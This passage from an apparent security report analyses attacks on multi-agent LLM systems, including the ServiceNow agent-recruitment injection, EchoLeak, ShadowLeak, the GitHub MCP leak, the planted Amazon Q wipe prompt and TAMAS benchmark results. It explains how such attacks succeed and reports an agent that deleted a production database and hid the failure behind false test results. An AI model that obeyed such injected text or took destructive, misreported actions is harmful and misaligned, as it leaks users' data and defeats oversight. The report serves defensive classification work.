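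Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents where only an administrator could use them. One read support tickets and categorised them. The other could read, create and change records. He also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The ordinary user submitted a ticket with hidden aims. Its description contained instructions to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, with the help of other agents if necessary.
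2. The administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket, which was a normal request.
3. The first agent read the description and treated the instructions as part of its task. It had no tool for changing records, so the platform looked for an agent that did.
4. The record-management agent read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the restricted information.

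The agents acted with the administrator's privileges because, by default, they use the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text they read. The platform's access rules had correctly stopped the ordinary user from opening the restricted ticket, but they then allowed the agents to open it for that user. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with an extra agent between the attacker and the administrator's privileges.

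Three default settings made the handoff possible. The available language models supported agent discovery, the platform grouped agents from the same channel into one team, and it made newly published agents discoverable. AppOmni found that many administrators didn't realise they had created a team. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

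Costello called the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow confirmed that this was intended and updated its documentation. The attack also depended on the agents' tools running without human approval, so a company that required approval for changes to records would have had a chance to stop it.

AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors such agents, published no success rate, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. MIT's AI Agent Index classes the case as risk research, not an incident. The case is still stronger evidence than most laboratory tests that the problem exists in practice, because the agents were standard on a commercial platform and were connected by its default settings.

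### How layout affects a hostile member's influence

A hostile member doesn't need to intercept messages or plant text, since the other agents already expect to hear from it. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how much influence such an agent has when it simply refuses to change its mind. They adapted a model from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which an agent's belief after each round is

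$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}b_j(t)$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s belief in round $t$, expressed as a probability for each possible answer, and $s_i$ is its initial belief. The first term pulls the agent back to its initial belief, with strength $\gamma_i$. The second keeps it near its current belief, with strength $\alpha_i$. The third moves it towards its peers' beliefs, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent $j$. If nothing pulls the honest agents back to their initial beliefs ($\gamma_i = 0$), a single agent that never changes its belief will eventually bring every agent connected to it to the same belief.

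When honest agents do keep some attachment, the attacker gets only a share of the final average opinion. That share depends on the number of agents $N$, the weight $w_a$ that others give the attacker, and $\psi$, which measures how strongly peers pull an honest agent compared with its initial belief. The share is $(1+H)/N$, where the 1 stands for the attacker's own belief and $H$ adds up its influence on all the honest agents. For an attacker at the centre of a star, in a complete group, and at the edge of a star, $H$ is

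$$H_{\text{hub}} = (N-1)\psi$$

$$H_{\text{complete}} = (N-1)\,\frac{\psi w_a}{1-\psi+\psi w_a}$$

$$H_{\text{edge}} = \left[1+(N-2)\psi\right]\frac{\psi w_a}{1-\psi^2+\psi^2 w_a}$$

With six agents, equal attention to all neighbours ($w_a = 0.2$) and $\psi = 0.5$, the attacker's shares are 58%, 31% and 23%. At the hub, $w_a$ drops out of the formula because the other agents receive messages only from the hub. Adding honest agents therefore does little to reduce the hub attacker's share, which approaches $\psi$ as $N$ grows. The other two shares approach zero if attention stays equal.

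Abedini and colleagues tested this with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Groups of six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and the attacker defended a wrong answer throughout. The attack's success rate was the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that the group got right without an attacker. It averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in a complete group and 24% with the attacker at the edge. These rates follow the predicted order, although they measure a different quantity from the shares of opinion above.

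An orchestrator sits at the hub, so a compromised one is especially dangerous. Outsiders more often reach the agents at the edge, which read web pages and documents. The 24% figure may understate the risk from edge agents in a working system, because the central agent in the experiment had its own answer to defend. The Shop Manager has no independent opinion about the brakes and relies on the Mechanic's report.

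A reputation system can also backfire. In a further test, the system's owner scored agents on ten warm-up questions and attached the scores to their messages. With GPT-5 mini, this cut the attacker's success rate from 19% to 2%. But when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and then started lying, its success rate rose to 83%. As instructed, the other agents followed highly rated peers.

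### Spread through chains and open groups

In a chain, one agent that drops the hostile text can protect every agent after it, provided the later agents can't see the earlier messages. If each of five handoffs independently preserved the text 80% of the time, it would survive them all only 33% of the time. But later agents can't correct an earlier mistake by comparing several accounts, which helps explain why tampering was so effective in He and colleagues' chains.

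In an open group, the text can reach each agent by more than one route. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The text reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns. The town of 50 took about 10.7 turns, little more than twice as long for five times as many agents. The spread was fast at first, then slowed as carriers increasingly met agents that already had the text. If each agent talks to one other per turn, the number of carriers can at most double each turn, so reaching 50 agents would take at least six turns.

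This spread depended on how agents chose what to remember as well as on how they talked. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, selected partly by how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the text also manipulated the rating, its score rose to 10 and the infection spread throughout the town.

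Stored copies also make cleanup hard, because disconnecting the first compromised agent doesn't remove what others have saved. Yang and colleagues found much less research on recovery than on spread. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found a similar gap. Only 9 of its 144 classifications concerned slow or delayed attacks on coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem or governance. One person did the classifying, so the exact count is debatable, but most experiments clearly stop long before a real deployment would.

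### When several agents make the difference

An attack on a multi-agent system may not depend on the interaction between agents. To check, Yang and colleagues propose removing the interaction and running the attack again. If the attack works just as well, the weakness is in the individual agent. If it works less often or does less damage, the interaction amplified the weakness. If it no longer works, the interaction created the weakness. Some failures, such as secret collusion in a vote, can't exist without several agents, so they need a different comparison.

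The answer can depend on which tools the single-agent version has. In the ServiceNow case, stopping the ticket-reading agent from recruiting others would have prevented the copying, because that agent couldn't change records. A single agent that could both read tickets and change records would have been vulnerable to an ordinary indirect injection. The danger came from connecting untrusted text to a powerful tool, and agent discovery made that connection without an administrator having to choose it.

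Adding agents can also reduce the risk. In He and colleagues' tests, discussion made wrong answers harder to plant, and the Validator in Safin and colleagues' chain rejected every unsafe action that came with a forged approval. But agreement among agents is weak evidence if they use the same model or rely on the same web page. Three agents that have all read the false recall notice will agree about the brake part, and asking a fourth won't help unless it checks with the manufacturer.

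## How the four categories overlap in published incidents

One of OWASP's scenarios for tool misuse describes an attacker who uses prompt injection to "manipulate the AI's goal, leading it to misuse a shell tool". Three of the four names fit this attack because each describes a different aspect of it. Prompt injection is the way in, goal manipulation is the effect on the agent's decisions, and tool misuse is the effect on its actions. The fourth name, communication poisoning, describes where trust failed, which is between agents. All four names fit the ServiceNow attack, in which a support ticket led one agent to recruit a more powerful one, if redirecting a job that ran through two agents counts as changing a goal over several steps.

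If this account is right, different categories should apply at different stages of an attack, and each category should sometimes apply on its own. Published incidents support the first prediction better than the second.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker had no access to Copilot and only had to email an employee. The employee did not have to click on anything, only to ask Copilot a question later.

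*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches the steps of the attack to OWASP's 2023 list of risks for language-model applications. The table shows these matches next to the four categories.

| Stage | What happened | Which of the four names apply | Category in Reddy and Gujral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An email with the attacker's instructions passed Microsoft's injection filter | None yet, since no model had acted on the text | Prompt injection |
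| Retrieval | An employee asked a question, and Copilot fetched the email along with company material | None | Excessive agency |
| Selection | The model followed the email and picked out sensitive details from its context | Prompt injection | No separate entry |
| Output | The model put those details into a web address in its answer | Prompt injection | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure |
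| Transmission | The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, through a trusted Microsoft service | None | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure |
| Concealment | The answer did not mention the email | Prompt injection | Overreliance |

The email got past the filter because it read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The researchers also wrote it to match questions on many topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. Retrieval worked as Microsoft had designed it. The data then got out through a conventional web-security failure. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but its link filter missed an unusual way of writing them. A complete link filter would have stopped this leak even if the model had still obeyed the email.

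*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes a similar point by treating EchoLeak as a combination of conditions.

 

According to that 2026 paper, the attack needed an outside email, an assistant with access to company content, a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a way for data to leave. Of these four conditions, only the third is prompt injection.

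In the article that launched OWASP's Top 10 for agents, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as their example of Agent Goal Hijack. The label fits only in the loose sense that the answer served the attacker instead of the employee. Every successful injection hijacks a goal in that sense, so the category would add nothing. EchoLeak could work within a single answer, with no plan to alter and no later decisions to affect. The label is more plausible if the email stays in the context and keeps shaping replies over a longer conversation, which Ravia reports was also possible.

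Tool misuse doesn't fit well either. Copilot could not send emails by itself, and the employee's browser, not the model, made the request that carried the data out. A small difference makes ShadowLeak, a later attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a case of tool misuse. It also began with an email containing hidden instructions, but the agent itself visited the attacker's address, using the browsing tool it had for research. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers reported success in all of their repeated controlled tests. The distinction matters for detection because ShadowLeak's request came from the service's own servers, so a company watching its employees' browsers and computers might have seen no trace of it.

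Communication poisoning does not apply to EchoLeak because there was no second agent. It would have applied if Copilot had passed its answer to an agent that relied on it.

### Whether each category occurs alone

Prompt injection can occur without the other three. In one OWASP scenario, hidden instructions make a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The assistant only writes an answer, and the user then transfers the money with their own banking access. OWASP files the scenario under human manipulation (T15), which describes the victim's mistake, so the prompt injection appears only in the scenario's text.

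Whether tool misuse occurs without the other three threats depends on whether its definition requires an attacker. The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police is an example if no attacker is required. If one is required, none of OWASP's scenarios clearly qualifies, because the attacker generally reaches the tool by deceiving the model through a prompt, a stored memory or a searchable database. The booking scenario with 500 seats might be an exception if the attacker altered the function call directly, but then the model would not have chosen the number, and the case would be an ordinary software attack.

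Goal manipulation is the hardest category to isolate. The insecure invoice agent came close, since an appeal to its own aims changed its decision without an obvious injected command. But it then approved a payment it should have rejected, which is harmful use of a permitted function. OWASP's reflection loop involves no harmful tool call, but it may not change the agent's objective. OWASP's corrupted self-improvement scenario is probably the best candidate. An attacker could give an agent false ratings for its past work, which would change its later decisions without any text posing as an instruction, but OWASP's version still ends in unauthorised actions. None of the published incidents examined here shows goal manipulation alone, and there may be few to find, because people usually notice a changed goal from the agent's actions.

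Communication poisoning can occur alone when the false content is a claim rather than a command. In the experiment with a forged approval, the planted claim led the reviewing agent to block legitimate work, but no tool did any harm and the reviewer's objective stayed the same. One OWASP scenario involves intercepting, altering and delaying messages between agents. A delay alone involves no deceptive text, so it would fit OWASP's broad category but not a definition that requires false or hostile content.

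The categories therefore describe different but related aspects of an incident. An injection can fail to affect any action, but harmful actions and altered goals must have a cause, and when an attacker causes them, it is usually through text.

### How classifiers disagree

#### Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker got destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's open-source repository, and the release process included it automatically. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the planted text was a prompt giving an AI agent the goal of wiping the user's system.

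Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this case to illustrate tool misuse, while the version of OWASP's threat guide released alongside their article lists it under supply chain attacks. Tool misuse is what the attacker wanted the text to cause, and the supply chain is how the text got in. AWS found that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so only the supply chain attack took place.

Other sources classified the same event differently. The public vulnerability record, reproduced in stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0*, lists the weakness as "Embedded Malicious Code", which describes the contents of the package. The OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) comes from a monitor that separates incidents from hazards. Its AI-generated summary credits safeguards with preventing damage, though AWS's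 account suggests that luck played a larger part.

The planted text also fits the definition of an attempted prompt injection, and its stated goal would have replaced the user's. But it arrived inside trusted software, which a filter for hostile web pages would not have checked. A separate AWS bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), covers a more typical injection problem in the same product. A user with an open chat session had to deliberately access a malicious file, and the assistant could run certain commands without asking for confirmation. Replacing an access token would not have fixed that problem, nor would a confirmation prompt have kept the July attacker out of the repository.

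#### Replit

The Replit case, in which a coding agent deleted a customer's production database, appears under Rogue Agents in the launch article and under supply chain attacks in the threat guide. The supply chain label is hard to defend because OWASP cites poor separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts, none of which is a compromised component from a supplier.

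One reason to call the agent rogue is that, according to OWASP's guide, false test results hid the failure. Some of the evidence is ambiguous, because rogue behaviour and plain error would look much the same to the customer, Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him he could not roll back the deletion. Lemkin recovered the data manually, and thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known what recovery options existed.

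Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These remedies are easier to classify because they limit what a permitted tool can damage, whatever the agent's reason for using it. Tool misuse without an attacker therefore seems the most useful description of the incident, though neither OWASP document used it.

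#### The GitHub connector

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on agents connected to GitHub through its official MCP server. The user in the demonstration had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can report an issue on a public repository, so the attacker posted one containing instructions. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the attacker's text, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

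The researchers used Claude 4 Opus, then a new model. By default the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, though Invariant Labs notes that many users allow all calls and stop watching them. The attack was an indirect prompt injection, and the harmful sequence of permitted calls was tool misuse. The other two categories, goal manipulation and agent communication poisoning, fit poorly because the demonstration involved one agent and one task.

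Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead cite the case as an example of supply chain vulnerabilities, in which someone poisons a component that the agent loads. Invariant Labs stresses that the tools were fully trusted and the server's code was not at fault. A company that treated the case as a supply chain problem might check the server's publisher and signature, find no problem with either, and still be exposed. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the agent from moving from public to private data.

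In August, GitHub (2025) added a check that blocks tool calls containing exposed secrets, such as credentials, in public repositories, and presented it as a way to help protect against prompt injection. The check screens the data sent out through the tool, not the hostile issue. It should catch a leaked password but probably would not flag a salary or a travel plan.

### What the main taxonomies sort by

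OWASP's threat guide uses six questions to sort threats by what an agent can do and what it relies on. This makes sense before an attack, when a developer knows the system's design but not what an attacker will try. After an attack, one event may belong in several groups. For example, "agent hijacking", a term OWASP takes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent that takes in manipulated data and then does something unintended. The term covers both how the attack gets in and what results, and OWASP places it under both tool misuse and goal manipulation.

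Other organisations sort by different properties. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques by the attacker's immediate purpose, such as gaining access or getting data out. EchoLeak would fall under several of these techniques rather than one. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from older ones that agents make worse. Its safety category can include cases like Replit, which involved no attacker.

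Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, argue that sorting by one property at a time can hide the path of an attack. Drawing on 66 studies, they describe each threat with four sets of labels:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the part of the system affected, such as its goals, reasoning, memory or tools.
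- $\mathcal{B}$ is the boundary that the attack crosses, for example between two agents or between an agent and a tool.
- $\mathcal{P}$ is the security property that the attack violates, such as confidentiality or the integrity of the goal.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the kind of system in which researchers have tested the threat, such as a single agent or a chain.

Each set can contain several labels. The GitHub attack would affect reasoning and tools, cross the boundary between agent and tool, and violate confidentiality, with a single agent as the tested system. Goal manipulation and tool misuse correspond mainly to entries in $\mathcal{S}$, while communication poisoning corresponds mainly to the boundary between agents in $\mathcal{B}$. Prompt injection is harder to place because Baek and colleagues list it by its effect on reasoning and record separately whether it came through a user, a tool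 or the environment. Injection is therefore "a way in" only if the phrase means a kind of input and not a particular entry point.

The extra labels help explain results that would seem contradictory under a single category for attacks on communication. In the Agent-in-the-Middle tests, chains of agents were especially vulnerable to an attacker who altered messages. In MAMA, a study of how personal information leaks between agents, chains were generally among the safer layouts. Both studies concern the boundary between agents, but the first measured changed behaviour and the second measured lost confidentiality, and the attackers had different kinds of control.

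The scheme leaves out the order of events. Its labels for EchoLeak would include reasoning and confidentiality, but they would not show that the model followed the email's instructions before the browser sent the data, so someone investigating a real case would also need a timeline. The evidence behind the scheme is also uneven, since 16 of the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined in detail used a single agent and only six used several.

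### Whether the overlap spoils incident counts

When incidents fall into more than one category, the category totals exceed the number of incidents. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, maps every entry to OWASP's two lists and to frameworks from NIST and MITRE. If each entry had two labels from the same list, that list's category totals would add up to more than 14,000. Readers can correct for this double counting if they know about it. Assigning only one label per incident is a bigger problem, because the counts then depend on which question the classifier asked. The four examples from the launch article show how much this can change the counts.

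| Case | Category chosen by Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Did a model follow an attacker's text? | Did an agent misuse a permitted tool? | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Agent Goal Hijack | Yes | No | None |
| GitHub connector | Supply chain | Yes | Yes | None; a demonstration |
| Amazon Q | Tool misuse | No; the code did not run | No | None |
| Replit | Rogue Agents | No | Yes | Deleted data, later recovered |

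Prompt injection accounts for none of the four cases under the launch article's labels, because the agentic Top 10 has no code for it. It accounts for two if we count by how the attacker got in, or three if we include the failed attempt on Amazon Q. Tool misuse accounts for one case under the article's labels and two different cases under the table's question. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) makes the kind of claim that depends on such choices. Its opening example, however, is a supply chain attack that put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a software package used by many agent toolkits. People downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours.

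Organizations can rate the severity of the same flaw differently. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Defenders of the categories can reply that they were meant as a checklist, not for counting incidents. A checklist can list two threats separately even if one incident involves both, because each threat calls for a different check. OWASP recommends verifying tool calls before they run to prevent tool misuse, having a second model look for changed objectives to catch goal manipulation, and authenticating messages to protect communication between agents. OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* also offers a two-way mapping between its agentic Top 10 and the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which an auditor could use as a checklist. Its review of exploits from the second quarter of 2026 discusses six selected cases.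 According to OWASP's summary, the review advises readers to constrain tools and credentials, keep track of where input came from, and monitor actions, none of which requires a count.

Ravia makes a related case for adding categories, and proposes "LLM scope violation" for attacks like EchoLeak, in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia's comparison is with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Programmers had long known about these, but naming the kind that occurs in the stack, one region of memory, helped them develop a specific defence. By this standard, a category is worth having if it leads to a control that the broader name would not suggest. Aim sold such controls, so it had a commercial interest in the new name, but the standard is sensible.

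Using the categories as a checklist works when labels overlap, but not when a label is wrong. Calling the GitHub attack both prompt injection and tool misuse gives a developer two useful places to look, while calling it a supply chain failure sends the developer to inspect a server that worked correctly. Anyone who also wants reliable counts could use separate fields to record each incident's entry point, its effects, where trust failed and whether there was an attacker. The Replit incident, which had no attacker, would then count as harmful tool use but not as an attack.

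## How the analysis changes between an end user and a web content injector

Two incidents in the same categories can differ in who loses money and how much the shop knows about the attacker. Suppose a customer talks the repair shop's agents into a free brake job. The shop loses money, but it has the customer's name and the whole conversation on file. If a stranger's post on a parts forum leads the same agents to order from a fake supplier, the customer may end up paying, and the shop doesn't know who the stranger is.

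An end-user attacker, such as a customer, works through the application's normal interface. A web content injector is a stranger who controls only content that an agent may read. These positions roughly match direct and indirect injection, but those terms describe only where hostile text enters. An attacker's position also affects what they learn from a failed attack, whose authority they can use and who is harmed.

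### What each attacker controls and sees

An end user chooses the agent's task, writes the whole message and can reply to the agent's response. A web content injector can only put text on a page, and doesn't control whether an agent visits it, what task the agent is doing at the time or which tools it has. For example, text written to hijack a shopping agent won't work if the agent that reads it only summarises news.

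Injectors also differ in how much of a page they control. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. Site operators had written 80.6% of the instructions it found. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had published on a platform, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. A site operator can hide text from human readers, and could even show it only to AI agents. A commenter controls only the text of the comment, which a moderator may remove.

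The end user sees the agent's answer, including any refusal, and many products also show the steps the agent took. An injector usually sees none of this unless the attack makes the agent contact a server the injector runs. The injector may be able to tell from a site's logs that an agent fetched the page, but not what it did next.

An end user can test one approach, read the response and adjust, while a web content injector can edit the page but has little idea of what went wrong. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that contained 24 separate injection attempts. Including many versions makes sense for an attacker who can't see which of them works.

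The injector can get around some of this by becoming an end user too. Many agents are commercial products, so an attacker can open an account, send the agent to the planted page and revise the text until it works. The text may still fail against the victim's agent, which will have different tools, memory and a different task. A private system such as the repair shop's is harder to test against, although the attacker could pose as a customer.

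### Identity, authority and harm

Applications usually tie an end user's messages to an account, which gives investigators a place to start, although some chat windows need no login and attackers can steal accounts. After a web injection, the account in the log belongs to the victim. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker uses indirect injection to make an agent send malicious emails on behalf of a legitimate user. The recipients see that user's name, and an investigator must trace the attack back to a web page that may have changed since.

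Some injectors leave evidence that could identify them. Unit 42 found pages with hidden text designed to make agents send $5,000 through a legitimate payment service, which presumably has information about the account holder. But planted text often stays up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the affected pages and found that 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

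The attackers also differ in whose authority they use. An end user already has rights in the system, so attacking the agent gains them more access only if the agent can do something they can't, which is known as the confused deputy problem. A web content injector has no rights in the system and uses those of whoever sent the agent to the page. An agent with exactly its user's rights is therefore a poor target for a user who wants more access, but still a good target for an injector.

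An attack by an end user mostly harms the application's owner, though it can also harm other customers if agents share memory, or strangers if the agent can send messages. A web injection mostly harms the user who gave the agent an ordinary task, or that user's employer. The application's owner may learn of the attack late or not at all, because the loss appears in someone else's bank account or mailbox.

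### The four threats from each position

End users and web content injectors can both pose all four threats, but the type of evidence varies by attacker and threat, from scenarios to laboratory tests and text found on real sites.

| Threat | End user | Web content injector |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A user tricks an agent into running a database query that the user has no right to run (OWASP example) | A scam advert hides text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it (found online by Unit 42; no known success) |
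| Tool misuse | An attacker gets a booking agent to reserve 500 seats instead of one (OWASP scenario) | Hidden text tries to make visiting agents pay $5,000 (found online by Unit 42; no known success) |
| Goal manipulation | Howe appeals to an invoice agent's aim of working fast, and it approves an invoice over its limit (demonstration) | Product descriptions steer a shopping agent away from the cheap goods its user wanted (laboratory test by Jiang and colleagues) |
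| Agent communication poisoning | An attacker plants a false refund policy in memory that several support agents share (OWASP scenario) | A page imitates an error report, and the orchestrator has another agent run the attacker's code (laboratory test by Triedman and colleagues) |

OWASP doesn't specify who the attacker is in the booking and refund scenarios, but the natural reading of both is an end user. OWASP also notes in its guide that shared memory can let users affect one another. None of the eight examples is a confirmed attack that caused real damage.

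The end user has a clear advantage when an attack needs several steps in order. In another OWASP scenario, an attacker spreads attempts to gain administrator rights over many sessions, so the agent loses track of the earlier ones. In a third, the attacker keeps sending a request back and forth between agents until the system treats the request as if one of them had already validated it. Someone who controls only a web page can't decide when the next session begins or send a request back for another round. Goal manipulation is possible from a page, but the injector needs either several pieces of text that the agent will read in turn or a memory that preserves the effect.

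### One persistent user or many readers

Suppose that an attack works 1% of the time. If a user makes $n$ independent attempts, each with success probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

for 100 attempts. The user has an even chance after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299.

For a web page, the more useful quantity is the expected number of successes. If $N$ agents read the page and each has the same 1% chance of following the planted text, that number is

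$$Np = 100{,}000 \times 0.01 = 1{,}000$$

At the same success rate, one customer has a 63% chance of getting something they shouldn't have, while a stranger who injects content into a web page hijacks about a thousand agents. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, the customer's chance falls to about 10%, but the stranger still hijacks about 100 agents.

The 63% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. A model that resists a text once will often resist the same text again. In the extreme case, 1% of tasks are always vulnerable and the rest never are, so a user who repeats one task 100 times still has only a 1% chance. Claude Fable 5.1's uneven results across coding scenarios suggest that real systems lie somewhere between this and full independence. A user who learns from each refusal and changes the attack may do better than 63%. If the application's owner locks the account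 after ten attempts, the chance under the original assumptions is only about 10%.

The second sum doesn't need independence. Whenever the average chance is 1%, the expected number of successes is 1,000, even if all the agents share a model and fail together. But dependence changes how far the actual number is likely to be from 1,000. If $X$ is the number of successes and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two agents, the variance is

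$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = Np(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 31, so the page would almost certainly hijack between 900 and 1,100 agents. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 995, nearly as large as the expected number of hijacked agents. One page might then hijack very few agents and another several thousand. For an insurer or a company with many customers, that is a much worse risk than a steady 1,000 hijacked agents, even though the average is the same.

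Besides sharing a model, agents made by the same company usually process web pages in the same way. Khodayari and colleagues gave models the same pages in four formats. Models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs when a program had reduced the page to plain text, but in 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. Part of this difference arose because the raw responses were too long for some models and caused errors in 25.8% of runs. Still, a company's choice of format could raise or lower the risk for all its customers.

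The figure of 100,000 readers is also too high for most injectors. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common on sites ranked below 100,000. An attacker who owns an obscure site needs to attract agents to it, perhaps through search results, while one who wants a popular site's traffic can usually only post a comment or a listing there.

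### What TAMAS measured

TAMAS, a benchmark from Kavathekar and colleagues, is one of the few tests to put both kinds of injection into the same multi-agent systems. It has five simulated systems, for education, finance, healthcare, law and news, each with four agents. There are 300 attack cases, ten for each of six attacks in each system, and 100 harmless tasks to test whether the systems work. The systems have 211 tools in total, all synthetic. For example, a tool for posting to social media only returns a message that the post succeeded.

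The tests used ten models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Qwen3, and Llama 3.1 8B. The three layouts in the AutoGen toolkit differ in how they choose which agent acts next. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator plans the task and assigns each step. In Round Robin, agents take turns in a fixed order. In Swarm, the current agent chooses its successor. The table shows attack success rates averaged across the ten models.

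| Attack | What the attacker does | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Adds an instruction to the user's request | 81.8% | 78.6% | 67.6% |
| Impersonation | Adds a false claim that someone in authority made the request | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Indirect injection | Adds an instruction to what agents read while working | 27.4% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| Byzantine agent | Makes one agent give false or useless output | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
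| Contradicting agents | Makes two similar agents give conflicting output | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |
| Colluding agents | Makes two agents work together towards a harmful result | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |

At face value, the results suggest that an end user is a more effective attacker than a web content injector. Under Magentic-One, which uses an orchestrator, direct injection succeeded about three times as often as indirect injection, with an average success rate that Kavathekar and colleagues round down to 81%. The gap was much smaller in Round Robin, where indirect injection succeeded about twice as often as it did under Magentic-One. A plausible reason is that an orchestrator may never call the agent that has the attacker's tool, while in a fixed rotation that agent always gets a turn. The orchestrator doesn't give this protection against direct injection, because the attacker's text is part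 of the request it uses to plan.

Refusals explain little of Magentic-One's better result. Kavathekar and colleagues sorted each run into one of four outcomes: an immediate refusal, a refusal partway through, an attack that failed without a refusal, and a successful attack. For indirect injection under Magentic-One, only 3.6% of runs ended in a refusal, while 69% of attacks failed without one. The scheme has no separate outcome for agents that ignored the planted text and finished the user's task, so the 69% probably includes some of these as well as some agents that tried to obey it and failed.

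Some systems may also have resisted attacks because they were bad at using tools. On the harmless tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite under Magentic-One correctly called only 21% of the tools it needed, which may partly explain why indirect injection succeeded against it only 4% of the time. Poor tool use can't explain the results for GPT-4o, which called more of the necessary tools under Magentic-One than in Round Robin (79% versus 49%), yet indirect injection succeeded against it less often (8% versus 50%).

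#### CrewAI and the effect of one model

Seven of the models also ran in two layouts of another toolkit, CrewAI. Kavathekar and colleagues compare the toolkits with a safety score,

$$S = A_1 + 0.5A_2 - 0.5A_3 - A_4$$

where $A_1$ to $A_4$ are the percentages of runs with each of the four outcomes, from immediate refusal to successful attack. They rescale the score to run from 0 to 100 and average it over the six attacks. CrewAI scored 37.1 with an orchestrator and 36.0 with a fixed sequence, and the researchers credit its practice of assigning tasks to agents in advance.

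Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of this advantage. It scored 76.9 and 91.5 in the two CrewAI layouts, largely because it refused more often, but only 32.3 under Magentic-One. The other six models average 30.5 in CrewAI with an orchestrator and 30.9 under Magentic-One, so the evidence that CrewAI makes orchestrated systems safer is weak. Without Llama, CrewAI's sequential layout still scores higher than Round Robin, at 26.7 against 21.3, but by a smaller margin.

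#### How far the comparison holds

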